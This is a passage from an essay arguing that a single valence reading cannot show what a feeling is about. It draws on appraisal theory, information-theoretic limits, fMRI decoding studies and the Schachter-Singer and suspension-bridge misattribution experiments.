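| Ana | −4 | her father's death | having her father in her life | no one | certain | none | withdraw, seek comfort |
| Ben | −4 | the manager taking credit | recognition for his work | the manager | certain | some | confront |
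| Chloe | −4 | tomorrow's exam | passing | no one yet | uncertain | some | avoid or escape |
| Dev | −4 | his lie to a friend | being an honest friend | himself | certain | some | make amends |

The reading is the only column that is the same in every row. Ben and Dev are both certain of what happened and both have some control over what happens next. Their appraisals differ mainly in who is responsible, and the experimental evidence is also strongest for this difference. The rest of a person's row can change while the reading stays the same. If Chloe fails, she will no longer be uncertain and will have little left to avoid, but she may still be at −4.

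People can give nearly identical ratings to very different situations. *Fine-grained Affective Processing Capabilities* reproduces average ratings of short descriptions of situations, on scales from 1 to 9. A hurricane tearing the roof off a house scored 1.81 for valence, a panic attack 1.78, losing one's notes just before a presentation 1.90, and finding a cockroach on a pizza 1.92. Adding arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control) separates the cockroach from the rest, mainly because people felt more in control of it. But the panic attack and the lost notes still score almost the same, with 7.69 and 7.66 for arousal and 2.08 and 2.12 for dominance, even though the first description is of someone who thinks they are about to die and the second is of someone who cannot think what to say to an audience. These are averages from people reading descriptions, so they do not show that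 any one person would feel equally bad in both situations.

### One lost job, two appraisals

Faisal and Grace did the same job at the same company and lost it in the same round of redundancies. Both are at −4, and both feel bad about losing the job. Faisal thinks the company broke a promise to keep him on. He feels wronged and wants an appeal or an apology. Grace thinks a better employee would have survived the cuts. She is ashamed and wants to avoid her former colleagues, and an appeal would mean going over her record in front of them.

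An observer with a sensor and the company's redundancy list could tell that each of them feels bad and has just lost a job. The observer might correctly guess what the feelings are about and still mistakenly offer Grace a lawyer. Knowing what a feeling is about therefore only partly reveals what someone wants changed.

Faisal also has to decide whom to blame, which is separate from who caused the harm. Smith and Lazarus note that people whose jobs require them to hurt others often say they hate doing it but have no choice. They admit causing the harm but try to shift the blame to their role. If Faisal accepts this excuse from the manager who dismissed him, he may be angry with the board instead, even though his view of what happened to him has hardly changed.

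Grace's feelings may be harder to identify than Faisal's. *Negative Self-Conscious Emotions*, a textbook chapter, describes a 1997 study by Scherer in which people attributed both shame and guilt to something about themselves, and said they would cope by pretending nothing had happened. If Grace does this, her behaviour may reveal even less than her reading does.

One person can also see the same situation in more than one way. *The Challenge of “Defining” Emotions* gives the example of someone who may feel relief if they see a situation as a harm avoided, or gratification if they see it as a prediction come true. Grace might likewise feel ashamed in the morning and furious at the company in the evening, with a score of −4 both times.

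### Objections to appraisal theory

Appraisal theorists disagree about whether an appraisal causes an emotion or is part of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the causal view has more support in psychology, whereas philosophers tend to identify emotions with evaluations. Ellsworth and Scherer report that many appraisal theorists consider appraisals components of emotions. They doubt that experiments can settle the dispute, because the answer depends so much on what a researcher counts as an emotion. Premise 1 requires only that Ben's anger involve an appraisal, which is true on both views.

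A more serious problem is that the feeling may come first. Robert Zajonc argued in 1980 that feelings precede interpretations. Ellsworth and Scherer themselves accept that emotions bias later appraisals, so that an angry person is more likely to see other people as the cause of new events. Ben might have arrived at the meeting irritable and then found someone to blame. This would weaken premise 1 if the premise meant that appraisals always start emotions. It would not weaken the more modest claim that by evening, when he gives his rating, Ben's anger includes blaming his manager.

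Critics also suspect that the evidence is circular. People who have just said they were angry may report that someone else was to blame because that is part of what "angry" means. Researchers have tried to avoid this by writing scenarios with certain appraisals and asking people what they would feel, but the answers may reflect stereotypes about emotion. Ellsworth and Smith's reversed experiment helps because it began with appraisals, but the same students still reported both appraisals and emotions. Physical measures provide some independent evidence. In a 1989 study, Smith found that the effort people anticipated correlated with activity in the corrugator, the muscle that draws the eyebrows together.

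The circularity objection damages appraisal theory as an account of how emotions arise, but it does little to weaken premise 1. If blame is part of the meaning of "anger", then anyone who correctly describes Ben as angry has already attributed an appraisal to him. The objection would matter more if Ben had only a general bad feeling and chose the word "angry" because it suited the occasion.

Appraisals also predict emotions imperfectly. Ellsworth and Scherer report that statistical models using the main appraisal dimensions correctly classify about 40 to 50 per cent of the emotions studied. In a study with ten equally common emotions, guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time, so the models do far better than chance, but they are still wrong at least half the time. Some of the errors probably come from similar emotions, such as shame and guilt, and from people who feel several things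 at once. These errors count against using an appraisal profile to name someone's emotion, which Premise 1 does not claim anyone can do.

The same imprecision limits what an emotion word can add to a valence reading. Ellsworth and Scherer describe several kinds of anger, depending on the appraisal. Someone may feel mild irritation at a minor harm, or desperate rage as they lose control. If they feel firmly in control and believe someone has broken an important norm, their indignation may even be rather pleasant. A device that reported "anger" as well as −4 would rule out the pleasant kind, but would not show whether Ben believed he could do anything about the slide.

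Some emotions may lack the appraisals that the theory expects. Hormones, drugs and electrical stimulation of the brain can produce emotions without any change in a person's circumstances. Ellsworth and Scherer also question whether a goal has to be at stake when someone pities a stranger, enjoys watching a kitten play or is moved by music. They warn that inventing a need to explain each case would make the theory nearly circular. For some of these cases, the goal column of the table would have to stay blank, which is another reason to limit premise 1 to feelings such as the original four.

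## Why different feelings give the same reading

Faisal and Grace lost the same job and gave the same reading, but he wanted to appeal and she wanted to avoid her former colleagues. Premise 2 is the general claim that many different combinations of object and appraisal give the same valence reading. It is partly a mathematical claim about what a single number can represent and partly an empirical claim about how closely people's valence follows what they feel bad about.

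### From a thought to a number

Byrnes describes valence as a function that takes a thought in a particular person's brain and returns a single real number. He means motivational valence, but felt valence also maps a complicated state to one number. The number identifies the thought only if no two thoughts have the same number.

Mathematicians call the set of all inputs that give a certain output the preimage of that output. For the earlier function of object *o*, appraisal *a* and other influences *z*, the preimage of −4 is:

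*f*⁻¹(−4) = {(*o*, *a*, *z*) : *f*(*o*, *a*, *z*) = −4}

If a flawless sensor reads −4, the person is somewhere in this set. The set includes Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev, as well as someone with a migraine and nothing on their mind.

Byrnes's model also explains how unrelated thoughts could have the same valence, because it treats a thought's valence as roughly a weighted average of the valences of its parts. The thought of a teddy bear on your bed gets some of its valence from that bear, some from teddy bears in general and some from things on your bed. If all parts count equally, parts at −5 and −3 average −4, and so do parts at −5, −5 and −2. Byrnes allows for exceptions, such as enjoying the thought of an enemy's defeat, and the averaging rule may turn out to be wrong. But most rules that combine several quantities into one would also give some different thoughts the same valence.

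One object can also give several readings. Going to the gym may feel good when someone thinks of it as keeping a New Year's resolution, and bad when they think of the gym as loud, cold and smelly. A table that matched each reading to an object would therefore be unreliable even for one person.

By definition, two states that feel equally bad have the same valence, whatever they are about. There are infinitely many numbers between −5 and +5, so in principle every object could have its own. Ben's anger at his manager could be −4.0132, for example, and Chloe's fear of the exam −4.0178. But some digit would then have to depend on whether the feeling was about a manager or an exam, whereas valence depends only on how good or bad the feeling is.

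### How much information a reading can carry

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. Learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true removes one bit, and learning which of four is true removes two. A readout with *k* levels can carry at most log₂(*k*) bits. For the eleven-point Feeling Scale, the maximum is 3.46 bits, reached only if people use all eleven points equally often. Someone who only answers 0, 1 or 2 provides at most 1.58 bits.

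A finer scale raises this limit, but measurement error lowers it. Suppose a person's true valence varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the sensor's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point. If both follow a bell curve, a reading carries at most ½ log₂(1 + 2²/1²) ≈ 1.16 bits about the person's true valence, however many decimal places the sensor displays. If the object of the feeling affects the reading only through valence, the reading cannot carry more than 1.16 bits about the object either.

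Nor can software add what the reading lacks. Let *s* be anything that a program computes from the reading *r* and nothing else, and let *I*(*o*; *r*) be the average number of bits that *r* removes from our uncertainty about the object. A theorem called the data-processing inequality then gives:

*I*(*o*; *s*) ≤ *I*(*o*; *r*)

A chatbot that received only "−4" might reply that the person seems upset about work. This could be a sensible guess, because many people are upset about work, but it comes from the chatbot's general knowledge. The chatbot would have the same grounds for guessing this about Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev, and it would be wrong about three of them. A program that also had Chloe's calendar could do better, but it would be using more than the reading.

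These limits are upper bounds. In principle, 3.46 bits are enough to pick out one of eleven equally likely objects. In practice, the information a reading gives about the object depends on how much the probability of each reading varies between objects.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an observer knows that someone is in a situation involving grief, anger, fear or guilt, and considers the four equally likely. The readout has only two levels, "strongly negative" and "anything else". The chance of a strongly negative reading is 0.8 in grief and anger and 0.6 in fear and guilt. These numbers are invented.

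The overall chance of a strongly negative reading is 0.25 × (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6) = 0.7. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of grief after such a reading is 0.25 × 0.8 / 0.7 = 0.286. The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

| Situation | Probability before the reading | Chance of a strongly negative reading | Probability after a strongly negative reading | Probability after any other reading |
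|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grief | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.286 | 0.167 |
| Anger | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.286 | 0.167 |
| Fear | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.214 | 0.333 |
| Guilt | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.214 | 0.333 |

The observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. A strongly negative reading leaves 1.985 bits and any other reading leaves 1.918, so the average is 0.7 × 1.985 + 0.3 × 1.918 = 1.965 bits. The readout therefore removes about 0.035 bits on average. An observer who always picked one of the most likely situations would be right 30 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent without the readout.

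The result depends on the invented probabilities, and more extreme ones would make the readout more useful. If grief and anger always gave a strongly negative reading and fear and guilt never did, the readout would remove one bit of uncertainty, and the observer would name the right feeling half the time. But even then, a strongly negative reading would leave grief and anger equally likely.

### What arousal would add

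Suppose the readout also shows whether arousal is high or low, and the chance of high arousal is 0.9 in anger and fear but 0.3 in grief and guilt. These figures are also invented, and arousal and valence are assumed to vary independently within each situation. After a strongly negative reading with high arousal, the probability is 0.43 for anger, 0.32 for fear, 0.14 for grief and 0.11 for guilt. Together, the two measurements remove about 0.33 bits of uncertainty on average, more than nine times as much as valence alone.

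Most of the improvement comes from separating anger and fear from grief and guilt. Grief was more likely than fear based on valence alone, but if the person is also agitated, fear is more than twice as likely as grief. Anger and fear remain hard to tell apart, as they were on the coordinates for emotion words. The improvement would be smaller if real grief often involves agitation, as Russell believes.

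Suppose the observer also learns that Ben is angry and has two grievances. His manager took credit for his work, and his brother has failed to repay a loan. If both kinds of anger are equally unpleasant and equally agitated, every possible pair of readings is as likely with one grievance as with the other, so an observer who started at 50–50 stays there. The readings would help only if Ben felt differently about the two. If anger at the manager had a 0.8 chance of giving a strongly negative reading, and anger at the brother a 0.6 chance, such a reading would shift the odds to 57–43 in favor of the manager.

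Measuring more dimensions of feeling may help to identify what kind of emotion someone has, but any kind of emotion can be about a huge number of things. Chloe could be afraid of an exam, a biopsy result or a neighbour's dog, and even a perfect detector of fear would not show which.

### Valence in patterns of brain activity

A brain scan records far more than one number, but whether it can show what a feeling is about depends on what researchers extract from it. In *Population coding of affect across stimuli, modalities and individuals* (2014), Chikazoe, Lee and colleagues looked for patterns of brain activity that follow valence whatever produced it. In an fMRI scanner, sixteen people looked at 128 photographs for three seconds each. After each photograph, they rated how positive and how negative they felt on separate scales from 1 to 7. In the same session, they tasted sour, sweet, bitter,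 salty and tasteless solutions, 20 times each, and rated those too.

An fMRI image consists of small blocks called voxels, each covering hundreds of thousands of neurons. Chikazoe and colleagues compared the patterns of activity across voxels for every pair of pictures. In the orbitofrontal cortex, pictures that evoked similar feelings produced similar patterns, even when they showed quite different things. In the ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, the patterns depended mostly on whether a picture showed something animate. The orbitofrontal patterns for pictures also resembled those for tastes of similar valence, but the ventral temporal patterns did not.

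The researchers then predicted each participant's patterns from those of the other participants, for both the picture and the valence. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Region | Correct about which picture | Correct about valence |
|---|---|---|
| Ventral temporal cortex | 80.1% | 51.7% |
| Orbitofrontal cortex | 54.7% | 55.6% |

These results partly support premise 2. The activity that best identified the picture was nearly useless for identifying valence across people, and the activity that indicated valence was similar for very different sources. But 55.6 per cent is far too low for a dependable sensor. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex also identified the picture almost as well as it identified the picture's valence. This may be because the pictures differed in how good or bad they made people feel, which would itself help to identify them, or because the region also holds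 some information about content.

Average activity was less informative than the pattern of activity. Of the orbitofrontal voxels that responded to valence, 75.7 per cent responded to both positive and negative feelings. In the medial part of the region, average activity rose as pictures became either more pleasant or more unpleasant, so the average alone could not show whether a feeling was good or bad. *Separable and integrated pleasantness coding for appetitive and aversive odors* calls this kind of unsigned quantity salience. An odour rated −0.8 for pleasantness has the same salience as one rated +0.8.

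In the core of the amygdala, a small structure deep in the temporal lobe, the valence signal looks more like a single number. In *Neural representation of emotional valence in human amygdala and surrounding regions*, Bo, Cui and colleagues (2026) showed 60 pictures to 20 people, five times each, and tried to predict from their brain activity how pleasant other people had rated the pictures. The full pattern of voxels in the core amygdala did not predict the ratings significantly better than average activity there (correlations of 0.164 and 0.157). Both correlations are weak, accounting for less than 3 per cent of the variation in the ratings. Nearly all the voxels (98.8 per cent) responded more to unpleasant pictures than to pleasant ones. When Bo and colleagues included the surrounding tissue, the pattern predicted the ratings better than the average. Neurons inside a voxel may also differ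 in ways that fMRI cannot detect.

### A signature of unpleasant pictures

Activity from the whole brain gives much better predictions. In *A Sensitive and Specific Neural Signature for Picture-Induced Negative Affect*, Chang, Gianaros and colleagues (2015) trained a statistical model on scans of 121 people who had looked at pictures and rated how negative they felt from 1 to 5. The trained model has one weight for each voxel. Multiplying each voxel's activity in a new scan by its weight and adding up the products gives a single number, the predicted intensity of negative emotion.

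The researchers tested the signature on 61 people whose scans were not used to train it. Each person's predicted and actual ratings correlated at 0.92 on average. The signature always gave a higher number to a person's responses to pictures rated 5 than to their responses to pictures rated 1. These figures come from scans averaged over all the pictures a person gave the same rating. In the training group, the correlation for single trials was 0.66.

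Chang and colleagues also applied the signature to scans of people in physical pain. It distinguished unpleasant pictures from pain with about 93 per cent accuracy, but distinguished high from low pain only 61 per cent of the time, which was not reliably better than chance. They describe the signature as unresponsive to pain, which may be slightly too strong, since its output still correlated with pain ratings at 0.64 on average. But it doesn't measure every kind of unpleasantness equally well.

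The signature was much worse at distinguishing one unpleasant emotion from another. The researchers compared its average response to each picture with ratings from an independent study of how much sadness, anger, disgust and fear the pictures evoked. The correlations were 0.92 for sadness, 0.94 for anger, 0.94 for disgust and 0.88 for fear. A picture that made people angry and one that disgusted them could therefore produce much the same number. Chang and colleagues suggest that the signature may track a general negative response. They also note that the four ratings rose and fell together across these pictures, so the test could not have revealed much specificity even if it existed. A stronger test would include pictures that evoke sadness but not fear, and the reverse.

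### Whether a more general code carries less about its source

A later experiment exposed the same 55 people to painful heat, painful pressure, unpleasant sounds and unpleasant pictures, each at four intensities. Participants rated how much they wanted to avoid each experience in future, which is closer to a measure of motivation than of how good or bad the experience felt. The researchers then fitted one pattern of brain activity common to all four kinds of stimulus, and one specific pattern for each kind.

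The common pattern predicted ratings for all four kinds of stimulus, with average correlations from 0.31 for sounds to 0.66 for heat. Each specific pattern also predicted ratings for its own kind, from 0.25 for pressure to 0.64 for pictures, but mostly failed with the others. For pictures, the common pattern alone accounted for 21 per cent of the variation in ratings, the picture pattern alone accounted for 32 per cent, and the two shared another 25 per cent. So how bad an experience was depended on both a general component and one specific to the kind of stimulus.

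If someone's scan matched only the heat pattern, an observer would have good reason to think that the person was in pain from heat. A match with the common pattern would fit all four kinds of stimulus. In this sense, the component that generalises best does carry less about its source. In the ideal case, the pattern depends on valence and not at all on the source:

P(pattern | valence, source) = P(pattern | valence)

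When this equation holds, anyone who already knows the valence learns nothing more about the source from the pattern. The experiments show that patterns from different sources have something in common, but those patterns could still differ in other ways, just as two towns at the same latitude can have different longitudes. The experiments therefore do not establish that the equation holds exactly.

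Some brain regions do seem to contain information about both the value of an experience and its source. According to the review *Prefrontal cortex interactions with the amygdala in primates*, patterns in the human orbitofrontal cortex reflect which odour a person is smelling, while neighbouring tissue nearer the middle of the brain carries a value signal that does not depend on the odour. *Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex* found that activity in this middle area followed the value of both sounds and pictures. In the orbitofrontal cortex, a patch towards the side followed the value of sounds, and a separate patch towards the back followed the value of pictures. Whether a signal is general therefore depends on how researchers read the brain activity, and a region that holds a general signal may also hold information about the source.

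There is also evidence against a general code. *Representations of modality specific affective processing* describes an fMRI experiment with pleasant and unpleasant pictures and sounds. Brain activity was sensitive to valence within pictures and within sounds, but not across the two. If this is right, a sensor trained on pictures might not work for sounds at all. A working sensor would have to combine several specific codes, and it could then show whether the person was reacting to something seen or something heard, but not what that thing was. Ben saw the slide and heard about his brother's excuses by phone, so a visual code might point to the manager at the time, but by the evening Ben is only remembering both.

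In a separate group of 32 people, neither the common pattern nor the sound pattern predicted how unpleasant people found recordings of crying and gunshots. The sound pattern had worked for the scrape of a knife on a bottle, which is unpleasant simply as a noise. Crying is upsetting mainly because of what it means, as is a slide with the wrong name on it, so the common pattern's failure here matters more for emotions like his. These imaging studies support premise 2 best for brief reactions to pictures, tastes and pain. How far their findings extend to grief or guilt is much less clear.

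### Decoding what someone is seeing or remembering

If a valence pattern leaves out the content, another decoder could try to recover it from the rest of the scan. Such decoders have improved quickly, partly because language models turn descriptions of scenes into lists of numbers that match brain activity fairly well. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* found that these numbers predicted activity across much of the higher visual system while people looked at natural scenes.

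In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) used this correspondence to produce written descriptions from brain activity. Six people watched short videos in an fMRI scanner. Other people had written 20 captions for each video, and a language model converted them into numerical features. Horikawa trained a linear model for each viewer to predict these features from brain activity. To describe a new video, the method predicts its features from the scan and starts with a meaningless placeholder word. A second language model proposes changes to the text, and the method keeps the versions whose features are closest to the prediction. After 100 rounds, the placeholder has usually become a readable sentence.

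These sentences identified the correct video among 100 candidates about half the time, compared with 1 per cent by chance. When the viewers recalled videos after reading a short description of each one, the method picked the correct video nearly 40 per cent of the time for the most successful participants. Shuffling the words in the generated sentences made them less accurate, which suggests that the method captured some of how things in a scene relate, as well as the things themselves. The method worked almost as well without data from the brain's language areas.

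A decoder that identifies the right video out of 100 half the time removes about 2.3 of the 6.6 bits of uncertainty about which video it is, if the videos are equally likely and the errors are spread evenly. A single answer on the Feeling Scale could in theory hold more information, up to 3.46 bits, but that information is about how good or bad the person feels, whereas the decoder's is about the scene.

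But the errors can be large. *Brain-language fusion enables interactive neural readout and in-silico experimentation* (2025) presents CorText, a language model that answers questions about a picture from the viewer's brain activity. For a photograph of people cooking, it correctly described a group preparing food in a kitchen. For a photograph of a cat on top of a vehicle, it described a black and white dog on a park bench. With a similar mistake, a model might describe Ben as angry at his brother when he is angry at his manager.

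The method also has practical limits. Horikawa averaged five scans of each test video to reduce noise, although single scans also gave some usable results. According to the project's web page, Horikawa's *Mind Captioning*, testing the method takes an fMRI scanner and many hours of a person's cooperation. It has worked for deliberate recall but still needs testing on mind-wandering and dreams. Chloe's worry about the exam will often be closer to mind-wandering than to deliberate recall. Horikawa calls the method an "interpretive interface" because the text it produces depends on the captions, the videos and the language models as well as on the brain.

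### Present in mind or the object of a feeling

Horikawa told the caption writers to describe what was visible and leave out emotional reactions, so the decoder recovers what people see or remember but rarely how they feel about it. An obvious next step is to add a separate emotion decoder.

Mohammed, Gu and Fang (2026) did this in a preprint, *EmoMind*, using scans from Horikawa's six viewers. One part of their system uses a scan to retrieve a neutral caption for the scene from a collection of existing captions. Another uses the same scan to predict 34 emotion scores, for states such as fear, joy, nostalgia and awe. A language model then rewrites the neutral caption to fit the scores. They report that the system outperformed GPT-4 prompted with emotion labels on measures that included how well the captions reflected differences between individuals.

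The system produces thirty-four scores and names a scene, which is much more than a valence readout, but it still doesn't show what the feeling is about. Suppose its output for one viewer is "a terrifying dog runs across a beach". The sentence makes the dog the object of the fear, but the system recovered the dog and the fear separately, and the language model joined them. The viewer might have been afraid for a child standing near the water.

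In one of the preprint's tests, Mohammed and colleagues gave the rewriter a caption from one clip and emotion scores from another, to check that the scores controlled the result. A rewriter that does well on this test will attach any emotion to any scene. That is useful for controlling the text, but it means that a connection between emotion and scene in the text is not evidence that the viewer connected them.

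The emotion scores have a further problem, because the researchers trained each viewer's decoder on other people's ratings of the clips and used the same ratings for every viewer. If most people find a clip of a spider frightening, the target for that clip is fear, even for a viewer who likes spiders. The predictions can still differ between people because each viewer has a separate decoder, but the researchers didn't check them in training against what that viewer felt.

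The content a decoder finds in someone's mind may not be what they feel bad about. Esi, who woke at −4 with nothing in particular wrong, may be looking at a bowl of cereal. A decoder could correctly detect the cereal and a valence sensor could correctly show that she feels bad, but anyone who simply combined the results would wrongly conclude that she feels bad about the cereal. Similarly, Ben can be angry with his manager all afternoon while his attention is on a spreadsheet, and a decoder might find only the spreadsheet.

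A better experiment would keep the contents and the overall valence the same and change only which content the feeling was about. Ben could read two stories that each mention his manager and his brother. In one, the manager cheats him and the brother is a bystander. In the other, they swap roles. If both stories make him equally angry, separate decoders for content and valence should give "manager, brother, −4" for both. Only a decoder that detected the connection between the anger and its object could distinguish the stories. It would also have to work with new people and new offences, since it might otherwise have learned only who did what in each story. Horikawa's shuffled captions raise a similar issue, because "a bird eats a snake" and "a snake eats a bird" contain the same words. He accepts that it is still unclear whether his method would work for unusual scenes, such as a man biting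 a dog.

Some evidence suggests that such connections exist. *Prefrontal cortex interactions with the amygdala in primates* reports that when monkeys look at a picture that signals a drink, activity in the orbitofrontal cortex reflects the type of drink, its amount and its value to the monkey. This activity is close to a record of a thing together with how good it is. However, a drink of juice is far simpler than a stolen presentation, and the monkey expects one reward instead of having several competing worries.

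Another test would change what the person believes about the decoded content. If Ben is angry about the slide, learning that the manager did credit him should reduce his anger, but learning that the slide was blue instead of green should not. The new information has to reduce his anger by changing how he sees the event. This test will miss some objects because a feeling can outlast the belief behind it, as fear of flying often does. Ben's behaviour could provide separate evidence, as in the test suggested for Shargel's theory.

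To train a decoder to identify what feelings are about, researchers would also need examples for which they already knew the answer. In the laboratory, they can choose the video or write the story. For feelings that arise on their own, the obvious person to supply the label is the one who has the feeling. Horikawa similarly recommends checking a decoder's output for mind-wandering and dreams against people's verbal reports.

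## Misattribution of arousal and the gap between cause and object

Premise 3 of the argument is that the cause of a feeling does not show what the feeling is about. Even without a brain decoder, an observer could look for whatever happened just before a person's feeling changed. If Ben's valence fell as the slide appeared, the observer would suspect that the slide caused the fall, but this would not show that Ben's feeling was about the slide. The best-known experiments on this question concern misattribution, which is taking a feeling or bodily arousal to come from something that did not produce it. Some of them are among the most famous in psychology, but their replication record is poor.

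### The two-factor theory

If emotions are feelings of bodily changes, as William James held, each emotion should have its own pattern of changes. Critics replied that the changes are too similar across emotions to tell them apart. Stanley Schachter accepted the criticism, but agreed with James that an emotion without any bodily feeling would lack warmth and intensity. In 1962, he and Jerome Singer proposed that an emotion has two factors: arousal, which is much the same in every emotion, and a thought about the situation, which determines which emotion it is.

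On the usual reading of the theory, Ben is angry if his heart is pounding, he thinks his manager has wronged him, and he believes that what the manager did caused the pounding. This last belief connects his arousal to the manager, and so presumably makes the manager the object of his anger.

People usually know why they are aroused. The theory's most distinctive prediction is that people who don't will look to their surroundings for an explanation, and will experience the same pounding heart as joy in cheerful company and as anger in angry company. If this is right, even a perfect record of someone's arousal could not show which emotion they had, let alone what it was about.

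Schachter's theory assumes that arousal is a single, undifferentiated state. *Facial and Autonomic Manifestations of Emotion* contrasts this with the Laceys' view that an arousing event can raise activity in some bodily systems while lowering it in others. If the Laceys are right, bodily measurements might distinguish more emotions than Schachter allowed.

### The Suproxin experiment

Schachter and Singer told male students that they were testing how a compound called Suproxin affected eyesight. The injection was really either adrenaline, which speeds up the heart and breathing and raises blood pressure, or a saline placebo. The researchers gave each group a different account of the side effects:

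- The informed group received adrenaline and an accurate description of its effects, such as shaking hands and a pounding heart.
- The misinformed group received adrenaline and a false description, which included numb feet and itching.
- The ignorant group received adrenaline and heard nothing about these effects.
- The placebo group received saline and also heard nothing about side effects.

Each student then waited with a confederate, an actor who posed as another participant. With some students, the confederate acted euphoric, throwing paper balls, flying paper planes and playing with a hula hoop. With others, he grew steadily angrier as they both filled in an insulting questionnaire, then tore up his copy and stormed out. One question asked how many men the student's mother had had affairs with, and the lowest available answer was "4 and under". The researchers did not run a misinformed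 group with the angry confederate.

Observers rated each student's behaviour through a one-way mirror. The students also rated how happy and how angry they felt, on scales from 0 to 4. The table shows average happiness minus average anger, so a higher number means a better feeling.

| Group | Euphoric confederate | Angry confederate |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.98 | 1.91 |
| Ignorant | 1.78 | 1.39 |
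| Misinformed | 1.90 | not run |
| Placebo | 1.61 | 1.63 |

According to the theory, the confederate should have affected the informed students less because they could attribute their racing hearts to the injection. The results fit this prediction. The ignorant group scored 0.80 higher than the informed group with the euphoric confederate and 0.52 lower with the angry one.

The comparison with placebo is a stricter test, because it shows whether the drug added anything to the effect of cheerful or irritating company. The ignorant and placebo groups differed by only 0.17 with the euphoric confederate and 0.24 with the angry one, on a scale from −4 to +4. Schachter and Ladd Wheeler described the differences between adrenaline and placebo as "significant, at best, at borderline levels" in a summary published the same year, which the blog Replication Index quotes.

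Schachter and Singer offered two explanations: the situation may have aroused the placebo students anyway, and some of the ignorant students guessed that the injection was making their hearts race. The results were stronger without the students who had guessed, but removing participants afterwards makes a result less reliable.

All the averages in the table are positive, so even the students who were given the insulting questionnaire reported feeling more happy than angry. The researchers suspected that the students were hiding their irritation because they were earning extra marks by taking part. A valence readout based on these answers would have recorded a mildly pleasant state in a situation designed to make the students angry. Neither scale measured what the students were happy or angry about, so the experiment offers only indirect evidence about the objects of their feelings.

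### Attempts to repeat the result

Schachter and Wheeler gave people adrenaline, a placebo or the sedating drug chlorpromazine, and then showed them a comic film. People given adrenaline showed the most amusement and those given chlorpromazine the least, but the difference between adrenaline and placebo was not significant. A post on Replication Index concludes that the two-factor theory never had empirical support. It also quotes a letter in which Schachter complained that "ns", for "not significant", was meaningless in four of the 1962 paper's tables because "Nothing was tested". The comparisons with placebo were weak, as the post says, but a non-significant difference does not show that arousal has no effect, and the letter was about only those four tables.

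In 1979, Gary Marshall and Philip Zimbardo repeated the euphoric half of the original experiment. Their euphoric confederate made participants no more euphoric than a neutral one did, and adrenaline made them no more susceptible to him than a placebo did. In the same year, Christina Maslach used hypnosis instead of a drug, suggesting to participants that they would become aroused at a cue and forget why. They reacted negatively even when the confederate was euphoric. Maslach acknowledged that they may have reported more negative emotions partly because there are more words for negative emotions.

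Marshall, Zimbardo and Maslach concluded that people usually interpret unexplained arousal negatively. If so, someone who cannot explain a pounding heart may find it alarming in itself, like Price's Dannie, who wakes in a panic about nothing in particular, rather than simply adopting whatever emotion the situation suggests. This would connect arousal more closely with valence than Schachter supposed, but it would not help an observer identify what the feeling is about.

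Telling participants which symptoms to expect may reassure them without changing what they think caused their arousal. For *The role of information in attenuating behavioral responses* (1975), Calvert-Boyanowsky and Leventhal told 80 women to expect either symptoms of arousal or unrelated symptoms. They told some women that a noise would cause the symptoms, and others that the threat of an electric shock would. The women who expected symptoms of arousal made less effort to avoid the shock, whichever cause they had heard, and the researchers found no evidence that the women had misattributed their arousal. Reassurance could also explain why the informed students in the Suproxin experiment reacted less.

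Cotton (1981), in *A review of research on Schachter's theory of emotion*, judged the theory poorly supported but not disproved. Cotton considered misattribution procedures very effective but was unsure why they worked, and thought the most widely cited studies were generally of limited value. In a 1983 review, Rainer Reisenzein found no convincing evidence that emotions require arousal, or that people create emotions by labelling arousal they cannot explain. Reisenzein did find adequate support for the narrower claim that arousal from an unrelated source can intensify an emotion when people misattribute it.

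### The suspension bridge

A field study by Dutton and Aron (1974), *Some Evidence for Heightened Sexual Attraction Under Conditions of High Anxiety*, seemed to show that fear of a bridge could turn into attraction to a stranger. They sent interviewers to two bridges over the Capilano River in Canada. One was a narrow suspension bridge that swayed 230 feet above rocks and rapids, and the other was a solid wooden bridge ten feet above a stream. In a separate group of 30 men, those on the suspension bridge rated their fear at 65 out of 100 on average, and those on the low bridge rated theirs at 3.

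An attractive woman approached men aged 18 to 35 without a female companion. She asked them to fill in a questionnaire and write a short story about a picture of a woman covering her face. She then gave her phone number to those who wanted to hear more about the research. A man did the same with other visitors. Scorers rated each story's sexual content from 1 to 5 without knowing which bridge it came from.

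| Interviewer | Bridge | Accepted the number | Phoned | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Suspension | 18 of 23 | 9 of 18 | 2.47 |
| Woman | Low | 16 of 22 | 2 of 16 | 1.41 |
| Man | Suspension | 7 of 23 | 2 of 7 | 0.80 |
| Man | Low | 6 of 22 | 1 of 6 | 0.61 |

The men chose which bridge to visit, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Dutton and Aron recognised that a suspension bridge might attract thrill-seekers, who could be more willing to phone a stranger. Their report also has unexplained oddities, such as both averages for the male interviewer being below the minimum possible score of 1.

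To avoid comparing different kinds of visitors, Dutton and Aron ran a second study at the suspension bridge alone. A woman interviewed some men on the bridge and others at least ten minutes after they had crossed. The men on the bridge again wrote stories with more sexual content, scoring 2.99 compared with 1.92 for the others. Thirteen of the 20 men who took her number on the bridge phoned her, and Dutton and Aron reported that seven of 23 in the comparison group did.

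Szczucka (2012), in *Attraction at first fright?*, pointed out that only 19 men in the comparison group had accepted the number. With the correct figure, the difference in phoning rates, 65 against 37 per cent, is no longer significant (p = 0.08). Szczucka treats this as a failure to replicate the phoning result, which goes too far, because the odds of phoning were still about three times as high on the bridge. The confidence interval for that odds ratio, 0.86 to 11.78, includes both no effect and a very large one.

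Szczucka's other objections are harder to answer. In both studies, men on the suspension bridge were hardly more likely than the control group to accept the number, even though the woman was standing in front of them and any leftover arousal would have been at its strongest. By the time they phoned, the arousal had presumably gone, although an impression formed on the bridge could have lasted. Dutton and Aron also did not measure the fear of the men they interviewed, and some may have been exhilarated instead. Finally, Schachter's theory is about arousal that people cannot explain, and a swaying bridge above a canyon is an obvious source of arousal.

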